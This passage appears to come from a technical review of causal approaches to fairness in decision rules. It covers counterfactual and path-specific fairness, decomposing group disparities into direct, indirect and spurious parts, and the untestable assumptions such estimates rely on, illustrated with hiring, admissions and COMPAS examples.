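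P(Y(x1) | x, w) = P(Y(x0) | x, w)

Checking this means inferring what we can about the applicant's noise terms from the record, changing group membership, and recomputing everything that depends on it. Suppose a member of x1 has no license and lives outside the favored postcodes. The company hires such people 15 percent of the time. Having no license means the applicant's first random number is above 0.4, so there is a one-in-three chance that it is below 0.6, in which case the applicant would have held a license as a member of x0. Similar reasoning gives a two-in-seven chance of a favored postcode. As a member of x0, the applicant would therefore have had a 20 + 30/3 + 20 × 2/7 ≈ 36 percent chance of a job. Membership of x1 lowers this person's chance by about 21 percentage points, but lowers it by only 5 for someone who has both advantages.

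An average can hide such differences. If the company gave every member of x1 a 15-point bonus, the total effect would be zero. But applicants with the license and a favored postcode would be 10 points better off for belonging to x1, and applicants with neither would be about 6 points worse off.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision rule is counterfactually fair if it uses only factors that group membership does not affect. Their example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that leaves out race and sets prices by color alone will overcharge that group. If it uses both race and color, it can work out how much of a driver's preference for red reflects aggression, and in a linear model the resulting prices are counterfactually fair.

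Counterfactual fairness does not require demographic parity (equal acceptance rates), as *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) points out. In the earlier example of religion and hiring, the company hires believers less often, but its rule is counterfactually fair because it considers only education, which is a cause of religious belief and not an effect of it. Kusner and colleagues would question this example because they expect that whatever causes a protected attribute should usually be protected too. If a child's race is protected, for instance, the mother's race should be as well. Applied to religion, that principle would forbid employers to consider education.

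The definition also rules out using the license in our example, since membership of x1 affects who holds one. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, consider this too strict. They do not think it unfair that sex affected Berkeley admissions through applicants' choice of department. Their version requires that the decision about an individual stay the same when the protected attribute is changed along the unfair causal paths only.

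For the company with the license and the postcode, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Definition | Result | Discrimination found |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect, or effect on the treated | −15 points | 15 points |
| Controlled or natural direct effect | −5 points | 5 points |
| Natural indirect effect | −10 points | 10 points, if no mediator is acceptable |
| Path-specific effect, license allowed | −9 points | 9 points |
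| Direct and postcode effects, each with a 5-point threshold | −5 and −4 points | None |
| Unresolved discrimination, license resolving | Two open routes | Yes |
| Proxy discrimination, postcode as proxy | Postcode changes decisions | Yes, but not the direct penalty |
| Counterfactual fairness | Losses of 5 to 21 points | Yes, for every member of x1 |

### Building a definition into an algorithm

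These definitions can also serve as requirements for new decision rules. Nabi and Shpitser start from maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing a model's parameters so that the observed data are as probable as possible. They add a limit on the unfair effect:

maximize L(D; θ) subject to ε₁ ≤ g(D) ≤ ε₂

L is the likelihood of the data D under parameters θ, g is the estimated unfair effect, and the two bounds set the range allowed for g. The fitted model describes a "fair world" that resembles the real one as closely as the bounds allow. When the model is a linear regression and only the direct effect is unfair, removing that effect completely is the same as leaving X out of the regression.

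But new applicants still come from the real world, and their records reflect the unfair effects. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) describes this as a key difficulty with the method. Nabi and Shpitser address it by ignoring an applicant's actual values for some variables and averaging over the values people would have in the fair world.

They tested the method on Florida court records for COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They treated the effect of race through prior convictions as acceptable, but not the direct effect. In an unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from White to Black multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Limiting this odds ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 percent. Dropping race from the model lowered it further, to 64.0 percent.

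Accuracy fell more in census records, where the task was to predict who had a high income. When Nabi and Shpitser ruled out the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status, accuracy dropped from 82 to 72 percent. The constrained model had to average over marital status, education and occupation, so it predicted a person's income from little more than sex, age and nationality. Dropping sex from the model kept accuracy at 82 percent but did not remove the discrimination as they define it.

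Constraining the estimated effect can also fail to remove the true effect if the model is wrong. In a simulation with a true direct effect of about 3, Nabi and Shpitser fitted a deliberately incorrect model and constrained its estimated effect to within 0.5 of zero. A method that did not rely on the incorrect part of the model estimated the effect at 3.07, so the training had not removed the discrimination.

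Chiappa and Gillam object that averaging throws away fair information about individuals, so they correct the variables instead. For every applicant from x1 at our company, the linear version of their method would add 5 points to the predicted chance to cancel the direct penalty and 4 to cancel the average effect of the postcode. An applicant who lives in a better postcode than most of the group would still get a higher prediction because of it. For more complicated relationships, Chiappa and Gillam use neural networks to infer each person's noise terms.

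None of this requires a model to preserve the effects that the analyst considers fair. A lottery has no unfair effects, but it also ignores the license. Edström and colleagues, building on work by Plečko and Bareinboim, therefore also require that, along the allowed routes, the protected attribute affect predictions as much as it affects the real outcome. Our company's model would have to keep the 6-point effect of the license. Their method handles continuous attributes such as age. Some models cannot meet both requirements, in which case the method searches for a compromise.

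### Fair policies that leave everyone worse off

Some causal definitions allow little other than lotteries. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) simulates a college with 100,000 applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect applicants' preparation and their admissions test scores. The college sees only race and test scores. It wants to admit students who will graduate, and also values diversity.

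In one admissions study, the best policy under which changing an applicant's race would not affect admission was to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their score. The best policy that blocked only the direct path from opportunities to test scores was the same. Another policy with the same number of places would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

The reasoning starts with the type of applicant who has the best chance of admission. Fairness requires that this chance equal the average chance of all the types this person might have been in the other racial group. Since no type has a better chance, the average can be this high only if every type in it has the same chance. If changing race could turn any test score into any other, everyone must therefore have the same chance of admission.

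The general theorem applies when there are finitely many types of applicant and the definition compares people who are alike in every recorded feature. It also requires that changing an applicant's race could turn them into any type in the other group that has the same characteristics unaffected by race. Decisions can then depend only on those characteristics. If the college also recorded age, and race had no effect on age, it could select students by age but not by test score.

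The theorem does not apply if changing race would shift every applicant's score by the same amount. The college could then set cutoffs that differ by that amount and still satisfy the definition. Linear models like Chiappa and Gillam's example have this property, but Nilforoshan and colleagues doubt that real test scores do. The theorem also does not cover definitions that compare broader categories of people, including Nabi and Shpitser's.

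A second, broader theorem concerns policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that every stakeholder in a given class would prefer some other policy within the admissions budget. The stakeholders may disagree about how much diversity matters, but they must agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank applicants within each group. The value of admitting an applicant must vary continuously, without large clusters of applicants at exactly the same value, and each group must be able to include applicants worth admitting. For path-specific fairness, the definition must also compare people within a finite number of categories, at least two of which can contain members of every group.

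Under these conditions, path-specific fairness leads to a dominated policy for almost every possible population, in a precise mathematical sense. An efficient policy admits the best applicants in each group down to some cutoff. Once the college has fixed its budget and set the groups' cutoffs to satisfy one fairness equation, it has nothing left to adjust, so any further equation would hold only by coincidence. Nilforoshan and colleagues conclude that a college should state how much it values diversity and then pursue the best results, without constraining the causal paths.

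That conclusion depends on whose preferences count. The theorem's class of stakeholders excludes anyone who thinks it wrong to penalize applicants for a culturally biased test, even if penalizing them produces more graduates. The preferred alternative may also be illegal, since an efficient policy can require different cutoffs for different races. A lender that set different credit score cutoffs by race would be committing disparate treatment.

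Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, cite the result and agree that fairness and usefulness are almost always in tension. They therefore measure how much accuracy is lost by closing each route, so that an institution can compare that loss with the reduction in disparity. In their simplest model, with two groups of equal size, removing a direct effect of size α raises the average squared error of predictions by α²/2, so removing an effect half as large adds only a quarter as much error. They note that some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted a large enough loss of accuracy as a reason to let a practice stand.

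## Theory II: splitting the whole observed gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts

Effect-based definitions measure how group membership affects a decision. They leave out the part of a gap that arises because membership and the decision share a cause, which is sometimes the whole gap. Zhang and Bareinboim show this with an extreme version of their religious-hiring dispute. The company hires every educated applicant and nobody else. All nonbelievers are educated and no believers are, so it hires every nonbeliever and no believer, an observed disparity of −100 percentage points.

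The court's expert calculates the total effect, the effect on the treated, and the usual direct and indirect effects. All are zero, so the court still does not know where the 100 points came from or whether education accounts for all of them. To answer that, the expert needs to split the observed disparity into parts that add up to the whole.

### Counterfactual direct, indirect and spurious effects

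Zhang and Bareinboim calculate direct and indirect effects for the members of one group, x, and add a spurious effect that compares the two groups:

DE(x0→x1 | x) = P(Y(x1, W(x0)) | x) − P(Y(x0) | x)

IE(x0→x1 | x) = P(Y(x0, W(x1)) | x) − P(Y(x0) | x)

SE(x0→x1) = P(Y(x0) | x1) − P(Y | x0)

The counterfactual direct effect (DE) and indirect effect (IE) are Pearl's natural effects restricted to people in group x. DE is the effect of changing only how the company treats them, and IE is the effect of changing only their mediators. Swapping x0 and x1 in either definition gives the effect of the reverse change.

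The counterfactual spurious effect, SE, compares how believers would have fared as nonbelievers with how actual nonbelievers fared. Both terms set group membership to x0 along every causal route, so any difference must come from characteristics that membership did not cause. In the extreme hiring example, SE is −100 points. Had the believers been nonbelievers, they would still have lacked an education and the company would have rejected them.

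Each effect is zero if the causal diagram contains no route of its kind. If the diagram is right, a nonzero direct effect therefore proves that the company uses belief in its decisions. The company may still use belief when the direct effect is zero, because favoring believers in some jobs can offset penalizing them in others.

A spurious disparity can still be harmful. Zhang and Bareinboim speak of spurious discrimination alongside direct and indirect discrimination because a rule based on a confounder can harm a protected group without a good reason. In their example, education is a legitimate criterion only because they assume the business needs educated workers.

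### The causal explanation formula

Suppose the company also considers belief and location. Z is 1 for applicants who left school early, and W is 1 for applicants who live in a district the company favors.

| Probability | Nonbelievers (x0) | Believers (x1) |
|---|---|---|
| Left school early (Z = 1) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lives in a favored district (W = 1) | 0.7 − 0.2z | 0.5 − 0.2z |
| Gets the job (Y = 1) | 0.2 + 0.4w − 0.1z | 0.1 + 0.4w − 0.1z |

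Sixty-six percent of nonbelievers and 38 percent of believers live in a favored district. The company hires 44.4 percent of nonbelievers and 19.2 percent of believers, so the observed disparity is −25.2 percentage points.

We can get from one hiring rate to the other in three steps:

1. Start with the nonbelievers' rate, 44.4 percent. If 60 percent of them had left school early, as believers do, the rate would fall to 37.2 percent. The spurious part is −7.2 points.
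2. Next, give these people the believers' chance of living in a favored district, which is 20 points lower at every level of education. The rate falls to 29.2 percent, so the indirect part is −8 points.
3. Finally, apply the company's penalty for believers. The rate falls to 19.2 percent, so the direct part is −10 points.

The causal explanation formula states this in general:

P(Y | x1) − P(Y | x0) = SE(x0→x1) + IE(x0→x1 | x1) − DE(x1→x0 | x1)

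The last term has a minus sign because it measures what believers would gain if the company treated them as nonbelievers. The proof takes one line because each intermediate hiring rate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only the two observed rates. The formula therefore holds for any relationship among the variables.

We could also take the steps in the opposite order, beginning with the company's treatment and ending with education:

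P(Y | x1) − P(Y | x0) = DE(x0→x1 | x0) − IE(x1→x0 | x0) − SE(x1→x0)

In this example, the rate then goes from 44.4 to 34.4, 26.4 and 19.2 percent, and the three parts are the same as before. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that this always happens in linear models, where each part is a sum of products of regression coefficients. The indirect part, for instance, is the 20-point difference in location multiplied by the 0.4 that location adds to the chance of a job.

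### Computing the parts from data

To calculate these quantities from hiring records, the analyst needs assumptions about which variables affect which. Plečko and Bareinboim's template for these assumptions, the standard fairness model, sorts every recorded variable into one of four groups: the protected attribute X, confounders Z, mediators W and the decision Y. X and Z may share causes, but neither affects the other. Both may affect W and Y, and W may affect Y. The model assumes that, apart from the shared causes of X and Z, no hidden factor influences more than one group.

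Z and W can each contain many variables. In the records for COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, Z contains age and sex, while W contains juvenile offenses, prior offenses and the degree of the current charge. The analyst does not have to decide whether juvenile offenses affect prior offenses, because Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the direct, indirect and spurious effects are the same in any two diagrams that sort the variables into the same four groups, whatever the arrows inside each group.

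Under these assumptions, Zhang and Bareinboim show that ordinary conditional probabilities are enough. Write H(a, b, c) for the hiring rate of people whom the company treats as group a, whose confounders are distributed as in group c, and whose mediators follow group b's pattern at each level of the confounders:

H(a, b, c) = Σ P(Y | a, w, z) × P(w | b, z) × P(z | c)

The sum runs over all values of w and z. The three effects are then:

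DE(x0→x1 | x) = H(x1, x0, x) − H(x0, x0, x)

IE(x0→x1 | x) = H(x0, x1, x) − H(x0, x0, x)

SE(x0→x1) = H(x0, x0, x1) − H(x0, x0, x0)

Each effect switches the group in one position of H and leaves the other two positions alone.

These formulas use data on real people to estimate counterfactual outcomes. Nobody can observe where a believer who left school early would have lived as a nonbeliever. But if no hidden factor links belief with location, an analyst can infer how such believers would have been distributed across districts from where nonbelievers who left school early live. Similarly, the company's treatment of nonbelievers with a given education and location shows how it would have treated a believer with the same education and location. When there are many variables, an analyst can estimate the probabilities with regression or a neural network.

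The substitution needs records of real people to draw on, but the extreme version of the religious-hiring example has no educated believers and no uneducated nonbelievers. A company that hired by belief alone would therefore have left the same records. Suppose instead that 80 percent of nonbelievers and 30 percent of believers are educated, which makes the disparity −50 points. The records now include educated believers, all of whom got the job, and uneducated nonbelievers, none of whom did. The formulas give zero for the direct and indirect effects and −50 for the spurious effect.

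### When the parts depend on the order

If one number in the example with three routes changes, the two versions of the formula give different values for the parts of the disparity. Suppose living in a favored district still adds 40 points to a nonbeliever's chance of a job but adds only 20 to a believer's, so a believer's chance is 0.1 + 0.2w − 0.1z. The company then hires 11.6 percent of believers, and the disparity widens to −32.8 points.

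| Order of the steps | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education, location, treatment | −17.6 | −8.0 | −7.2 | −32.8 |
| Treatment, location, education | −23.2 | −4.0 | −5.6 | −32.8 |

The cause is an interaction between belief and district. The penalty for being a believer is 10 points outside the favored districts and 30 points inside them, so the average penalty is 10 points plus 20 points times the share of people who live in a favored district. That share is 66 percent among nonbelievers, which gives 23.2 points, and 38 percent among believers, which gives 17.6. The indirect part changes for a similar reason. Believers' lower chance of living in a favored district puts them 8 points behind if living there adds 40 points, but only 4 if it adds 20.

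The three steps can come in six orders. The direct part is 17.6 points whenever treatment changes last and 23.2 whenever it changes first. The two orders with treatment in the middle give 19.2 and 21.6. As with the choice of reference rates in the Kitagawa decomposition, more data would not determine which order to use.

Interaction can have much larger effects. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the groups' acceptance rates differ by less than 1 percentage point. Changing group membership along the direct route alone lowers the acceptance rate by about 81 points, and changing it along the indirect route alone lowers it by about 80. When both change together, the rate returns to where it started, so an auditor who looked only at the raw gap would miss both effects.

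The two direct parts in the table measure the effects of two different changes in treatment. If the company started treating believers as it treats nonbelievers, the believers' hiring rate would rise by 17.6 points, from 11.6 to 29.2 percent, leaving a gap of 15.2 points. If the company instead extended its harsher treatment to nonbelievers, their rate would fall by 23.2 points, from 44.4 to 21.2 percent, leaving a gap of 9.6 points. The 17.6-point figure is the relevant one for a complaint about what believers have lost.

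An analyst should therefore report the direct part in both orders and state the change in treatment that each one describes. If the two values differ much, the report should also give the penalty at each level of the mediator, which here is 10 points outside the favored districts and 30 inside. These penalties do not depend on the order, and a court or a manager can use them to see where the problem is.

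Plečko and Bareinboim also use symmetrized effects, which average the effects of the two directions of change for a fixed group. For nonbelievers, the direct part is 21.2 points, the indirect part 6 and the spurious part 5.6, which still add up to 32.8. A single set of numbers makes companies easier to compare, but 21.2 points is not the effect of either change in treatment.

Interaction also makes the effects of a policy harder to predict. Zhang and Bareinboim estimate the effect of closing a route by dropping its term from the formula. In a simulated example with a gap of 35.2 points, they attribute 23.1 points to the spurious route, 7.5 to the direct route and 4.6 to the indirect route, and conclude that closing the spurious route would reduce the gap most.

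In the example with believers, this shortcut can give the wrong answer. Dropping the 8-point indirect part suggests that the gap would shrink to 24.8 points if believers were as likely as equally educated nonbelievers to live in favored districts. The gap would actually be 28.8 points, because living in a favored district raises the hiring rate less for believers than for nonbelievers. To find a policy's effect, an analyst should calculate the hiring rates under that policy directly.

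### Finer subpopulations

Even when the parts add up, an average over a group can hide discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a startup that considers applicants' sex, age and whether they have a doctorate. Being a woman lowers the chance of a job by 20 percentage points among younger applicants, while being a man lowers it by the same amount among older ones. Half of all applicants are young, so these effects cancel out and the natural direct effect for the whole population is zero.

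The counterfactual direct effect for women alone is not zero. More of the women applicants are young than old, so on average they are 3.6 points less likely to get a job than they would be if the company treated them as men. Calculating the effect separately by age gives the full 20 points.

Plečko and Bareinboim arrange such measures in levels. From coarsest to finest, the levels cover the whole population, one group, people with the same confounders, people who share any chosen set of recorded characteristics, and a single individual. If a coarser measure detects an effect, finer ones will too, but finer measures can also detect effects that coarser ones miss.

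Finer measures can also help a defendant. Suppose a technology company gives men a 10-point advantage, but only among applicants with fewer than 20 years of education. The direct effect is about 9 points across all applicants but zero among those with 20 or more years of education, so the company can correctly say that it does not discriminate against very highly educated women.

Under the standard fairness model, records are enough to identify effects for the whole population, for one group and for people with the same confounders. They are generally not enough when the people are also selected by a mediator or by the decision itself. For example, to calculate the direct effect for believers who live outside the favored districts, we would need to know where those same people would have lived as nonbelievers, and we can't observe both locations for the same person.

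Counterfactual fairness, which compares decisions for people with given mediators, runs into this difficulty and so needs further assumptions about each person's noise terms. A rejected applicant might reasonably ask how likely the company would have been to hire them if they had belonged to the other group. Answering that question runs into the same difficulty and needs the same kind of assumptions, because the answer depends on the joint behavior of two potential outcomes.

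### Separate contributions of single variables

Three parts are too few when a court accepts one confounder and rejects another, as it may. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a judge who allows a reoffending score to reflect age, prior offenses and the degree of the charge, but not sex or juvenile offenses. The spurious effect combines age with sex, and the indirect effect combines juvenile offenses with the other two permitted factors. The judge therefore can't tell from either effect how much of the disparity comes from the forbidden variables.

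They therefore propose splitting the spurious effect among sets of confounders and the indirect effect among sets of mediators. One can extend the stepwise calculation to do this by changing one variable at a time, first the share of men, then the distribution of ages, and so on. The standard fairness model is not detailed enough for this. For instance, if juvenile offenses influence later offenses, the analyst has to specify this, because part of the effect of juvenile offenses then runs through a permitted variable.

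Choosing an order also becomes harder as variables are added. Two confounders, three mediators and the direct route make six steps, which can be ordered in 720 ways. Causal knowledge may rule out some orders as unhelpful, but an analyst who reports a separate figure for each variable should state the order used.

The three-part formula can also misstate the role of a single variable when there is only one confounder and one mediator. It sorts the disparity by how group membership connects to the decision rather than by which facts the company uses. In the original example with believers, the spurious part is 7.2 points, of which 4 arise because the company penalizes people who left school early and 3.2 because those people less often live in favored districts. A court that forbids the company to consider location should add those 3.2 points to the 8 points of the indirect part, so that location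 accounts for 11.2 points of the disparity.

### From a decomposition to a verdict

A decomposition does not say which parts are discriminatory. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, turn the legal defense of business necessity into a formal device, the business-necessity set, which lists the effects that a court or regulator allows. Their procedure tests a model's predictions, Ŷ, against the true outcome, Y:

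1. If an effect is outside the set, the corresponding effect on Ŷ must be zero.
2. If an effect is in the set, the effect on Ŷ must equal the effect on Y.
3. If any effect fails its test, the model fails.

Suppose the company with the 25.2-point gap trains a model using its past decisions as Y. A court allows only the spurious effect, which comes from education. The table compares four models.

| Model | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap | Result |
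|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies past decisions | −10 | −8 | −7.2 | −25.2 | Fails |
| Copies them, then adds 25.2 points for believers | +15.2 | −8 | −7.2 | 0 | Fails |
| Lottery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fails |
| Uses education alone, with an 18-point penalty for leaving school early | 0 | 0 | −7.2 | −7.2 | Passes |

The model with the bonus for believers closes the gap but fails because its parts only offset one another. Equalizing acceptance rates usually has this result. Plečko and Bareinboim consider linear models with randomly chosen coefficients and ask for the most accurate linear predictor with no overall gap. In almost all of these models, at least one of the predictor's direct, indirect and spurious effects is nonzero. Requiring a total of zero imposes only one condition on the three parts, and the most accurate way to meet it is usually to let them cancel.

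The model that passes deducts 18 points for leaving school early, whereas the company used to deduct only 10. The additional 8 points reproduce a disadvantage that once arose through location, which the court has forbidden the company to consider. The procedure allows this because it counts the route from education through location as spurious, but a finer split by variable would detect it.

The test falls between two familiar standards, depending on the choice of set. If the set is empty, no effect may remain, so the groups' acceptance rates must be equal. This is demographic parity, which the 2023 paper calls statistical parity. If the set contains every effect, the predictions must reproduce the whole influence of group membership on the outcome. This corresponds to predictive parity, under which people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome regardless of group.

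A model cannot satisfy both standards unless the true outcome is unrelated to group membership. Plečko and Bareinboim present the business-necessity set as a way to reconcile them, since intermediate sets give intermediate standards. Specifying the set makes the choice of standard explicit, but a lender and a borrower who disagree about credit scores will still want different sets.

Requiring permitted effects to match those on Y makes sense only if Y is worth copying. If Y is whether a borrower repaid a loan, a model that understates a permitted effect is less accurate. If Y is a company's past decisions, the requirement preserves whatever weight the company used to give to education, including weight that had no business purpose.

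With real data, the analyst has to use statistical tests instead of checking for exact equality. Plečko and Bareinboim applied the procedure to COMPAS with only the spurious effect allowed, and the scores failed because they showed a direct effect of about 6 points and an indirect effect of about 8. But a test may miss an effect if there are too few records, so a small lender could pass where a large one with the same practices would fail. A confidence interval for each effect would show whether the effect is close to zero or the estimate is too imprecise to tell.

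Business-necessity sets can also guide how data is corrected. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim adjust the confounders, then the mediators, then the outcome, so that each adjustment takes account of the earlier ones. At each stage, they shift one group's values to match the other group's distribution, unless the variable is in the set. This always removes the direct effect. It also removes the spurious effect if the confounders are outside the set, and the indirect effect if the mediators are outside it. Matching mediators and outcomes together does not guarantee that these effects disappear, and in one of their examples it leaves an indirect effect of −12.5 points.

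Zhang and Bareinboim also use the formula to judge the size of a preference meant to offset a disadvantage. If the indirect and spurious parts leave believers 15.2 points behind, they call a direct preference for believers "narrowly tailored" when it is between 0 and 15.2 points. A larger preference would reverse the gap. The rule limits the size of a preference but does not establish that the law permits one.

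### Outcomes that unfold over time

All of these calculations treat the outcome as something that has happened or not by a fixed date. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, extends them to the time until an event, such as death after admission to intensive care. The observed disparity becomes a curve. At each time t, it is the difference between the shares of the two groups who are still alive:

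P(T > t | x1) − P(T > t | x0)

Many records end before the patient dies, so Plečko first estimates each patient's probability of surviving past time t from group membership, confounders and mediators, using methods that allow for incomplete records. He then treats that probability as the outcome and applies the explanation formula at every t. The resulting three curves show how the direct, indirect and spurious parts change over time.

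In Australian intensive-care records, for example, Indigenous and other patients have similar survival after 80 days because opposing effects nearly cancel. More severe illness at admission lowers Indigenous patients' survival, while their younger average age raises it. An analysis of deaths at a single date could miss both effects.

The method also covers cases where several kinds of event compete. A patient who dies cannot return to intensive care, so a group with more early deaths may appear to need fewer readmissions. Plečko can split the gap in actual readmissions, deaths included, without further assumptions about how the two risks are related. To estimate how many patients would have returned if none had died, he has to assume how strongly the two risks depend on each other. He repeats the calculation with weak, moderate and strong dependence and reports the range. The resulting intervals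 for the direct effect on readmission are too wide to support a firm conclusion about its size.

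## What the estimates must assume, and what remains when assumptions fail

The formulas for direct, indirect and spurious effects yield causal claims from hiring or lending records only under assumptions about how those records were produced. An analyst can check a few of these assumptions against the data, but the others concern unrecorded factors or outcomes that nobody could observe.

### Consistency, interference and overlap

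Consistency means that the decision a person received is the potential outcome for their own group. Formally, in *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026), a member of x1 has W = W(x1) and Y = Y(x1, W(x1)). Consistency can fail when one recorded value of X covers different treatments. A mortgage file may contain the race an applicant reported, while a loan officer reacts to a name or a face. If the officer takes a Black applicant for White, the file shows x1 but the applicant received the treatment given to x0, and the data cannot reveal the mismatch.

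No interference means that the decision about one applicant does not depend on other applicants' group membership. Hiring often violates this because the number of jobs is limited. Suppose a company has 50 jobs and receives 100 applications from each of two equally qualified groups, x0 and x1. It hires 35 people from x0 and 15 from x1. The usual calculation implies that treating members of x1 as members of x0 would raise their number of hires from 15 to 35, but the company would then need 70 jobs. With 50 jobs, equal treatment would give each group 25. An analyst can ask the company whether jobs are limited, but usually cannot tell from the applicants' records alone.

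Overlap (also called positivity) means that the data contain comparable people from both groups. Both x0 and x1 must have members at every level of the confounders and, for direct and indirect effects, at the relevant values of the mediators. This assumption is the easiest to check, since the analyst can count the people in each category. But a failure can go unnoticed, because regression software still produces estimates where data are missing. If a dataset has no Black applicants with incomes above $300,000, the regression will estimate their outcomes by extending the pattern at lower incomes.

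### Hidden common causes

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists four assumptions behind natural direct and indirect effects. Three rule out unmeasured confounding between X and Y, X and W, and W and Y. In lending, the region where an applicant's family lived could confound X and Y if both racial makeup and lenders' standards vary by region. Family wealth could confound W and Y, as in the earlier credit-score example. Even randomly assigning X would not remove the confounding between W and Y, because credit scores would still not be randomly assigned.

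A hypothetical selective school shows how much a hidden cause of W and Y can distort the estimates. Half of each group is talented. The school admits everyone from the advantaged group and every talented person from the disadvantaged group. An employer then hires all the talented applicants and nobody else, without considering group or school.

| Applicants (each row is half of a group) | Attend the school | Get the job |
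|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, talented | Yes | Yes |
| Advantaged, untalented | Yes | No |
| Disadvantaged, talented | Yes | Yes |
| Disadvantaged, untalented | No | No |

The employer hires 50 percent of each group, so there is no overall disparity. But among the school's graduates, it hires 50 percent of the advantaged and 100 percent of the disadvantaged. School attendance is a collider, since both group and talent affect it. Every disadvantaged graduate is talented, but an advantaged graduate may not be.

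If the records omit talent and the analyst treats the school as an ordinary mediator, the formula for the natural direct effect applies the disadvantaged graduates' hiring rate to the advantaged group, all of whom attended. This gives a direct effect of 100 − 50 = +50 percentage points, which looks like a preference for the disadvantaged. The indirect effect is estimated at −50 points, so both estimates are wrong even though they add up to the correct disparity of zero.

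Now suppose the employer discriminates by rejecting half of the talented disadvantaged applicants. It hires 25 percent of the disadvantaged group overall and 50 percent of its graduates. That matches the rate for advantaged graduates, so comparing only the school's graduates would not reveal the discrimination.

An analyst cannot detect either mistake from the data. In the first case, an employer that really preferred disadvantaged graduates, and required them to have attended the school, could produce identical records. The total effect is still correct in both cases, at 0 and −25 points respectively, because nothing confounds group membership with hiring. Police data have a related selection problem because they include only people whom officers chose to stop.

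### Cross-world independence

The fourth assumption is cross-world independence. Among people with the same confounders, the decision a person would receive as a member of x1 with mediator value w must be statistically independent of the mediator value that person would have had as a member of x0. Nobody can observe both quantities for the same person, because the first is defined with the person in x1 and the second with the person in x0.

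The company in the earlier example hires 10 percent of unlicensed applicants from either group, but 50 percent of licensed applicants from x0 and 40 percent from x1. Since 60 percent of x0 applicants are licensed, the company hires 34 percent of them overall. If it treated them as it treats x1 applicants, but their licenses stayed the same, it would hire 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28 percent. The natural direct effect is the difference between these rates, −6 points.

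That multiplication treats the people who would hold a license as members of x0 as typical of everyone in how the company would treat them as members of x1. Suppose perfect experiments had established the 40, 10 and 60 percent figures. The combined hiring rate could still be anything from 0 to 50 percent:

- It would be 50 percent if everyone the company would hire with a license would hold one as a member of x0, and everyone it would hire without a license would not.
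- It would be zero if the people who would hold a license were exactly the wrong ones, so that each person had the license status with which the company would reject them.

The natural direct effect could therefore be anywhere from −34 to +16 points. *A First Course in Causal Inference* points out that no physical experiment can ensure cross-world independence. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) concludes that natural effects generally require untestable assumptions even with experimental data.

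The cross-world independence assumption can fail even without ordinary confounding. Suppose ambition determines who obtains a license in group x0, a lottery determines who obtains one in group x1, and the company rewards ambition only in x1. Nothing confounds license and hiring within either group, but the people who would hold a license as members of x0 are those the company would favor as members of x1. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) also gives a practical example in which the assumption fails without any confounder that the treatment affects.

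An analyst can avoid the assumption by estimating a controlled direct effect or separable effects instead. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) describes separable effects as splitting the treatment into two components, one for each causal path. In hiring, one component might be the name on the application and the other everything else that comes with group membership. An employer could in principle receive an application with only the name changed.

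### The recanting witness

Some path-specific effects cannot be estimated even when the records include every common cause. Suppose group membership affects who has a college degree. A degree affects hiring directly and also helps people get experience at a prestigious firm, which affects hiring too. A court accepts the degree as a qualification but objects to any advantage from the experience, because the firm recruited unfairly.

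To measure the unfair effect, the analyst has to give each person the degree they would have had as a member of x0 when the employer looks at the degree, and the degree they would have had as a member of x1 when the prestigious firm looks at it:

P(Y(x1, W1(x0), W2(x1, W1(x1)))) − P(Y(x0))

Here W1 is the degree and W2 is the experience. A variable that must take two values at once in this way is called a recanting witness. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl set out the recanting witness criterion in 2005. According to *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), the problem arises when a variable on a chosen path also affects the outcome through a path that was not chosen.

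Suppose 60 percent of x0 and 40 percent of x1 have degrees. The prestigious firm takes every graduate and nobody else, and the employer hires only people with both a degree and the experience, regardless of group. In the calculation, a person gets the job only if they would have a degree both as a member of x0 and as a member of x1. As many as 40 percent of people could meet this condition, if everyone who would get a degree as a member of x1 would also get one as a member of x0. It could also be that nobody meets it, if 60 percent would get a degree only as members of x0 and the other 40 percent only as members of x1. The baseline hiring rate is 60 percent, so the unfair effect is between −20 and −60 points, even though the analyst knows every rule.

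The analyst can still estimate some effects in this diagram. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) examines the four routes. Under the standard assumptions, data can determine the direct effect, the effect that runs only through the second mediator, and the combined effect of the two routes that begin with the first mediator. The data generally cannot separate the effects of those last two routes. A court would therefore get an answer if it accepted both routes through the degree or rejected both. A judge would have the same difficulty separating routes if she allowed a reoffending score to reflect prior offenses but not juvenile offenses, and juvenile offenses lead to later ones.

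*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) notes that an analyst can also calculate these effects when all relationships are linear and the noise terms are independent and normally distributed. The answer then depends on these stronger assumptions about the model's form.

### The diagram and the measurements

All these calculations require a diagram that classifies the variables correctly and includes every arrow that matters. Analysts can use data to test whether some arrows are rightly left out, because a missing arrow may imply that two variables are independent once certain others are held fixed. If a diagram has an arrow between every pair of variables, it implies no such independence, so data cannot test it.

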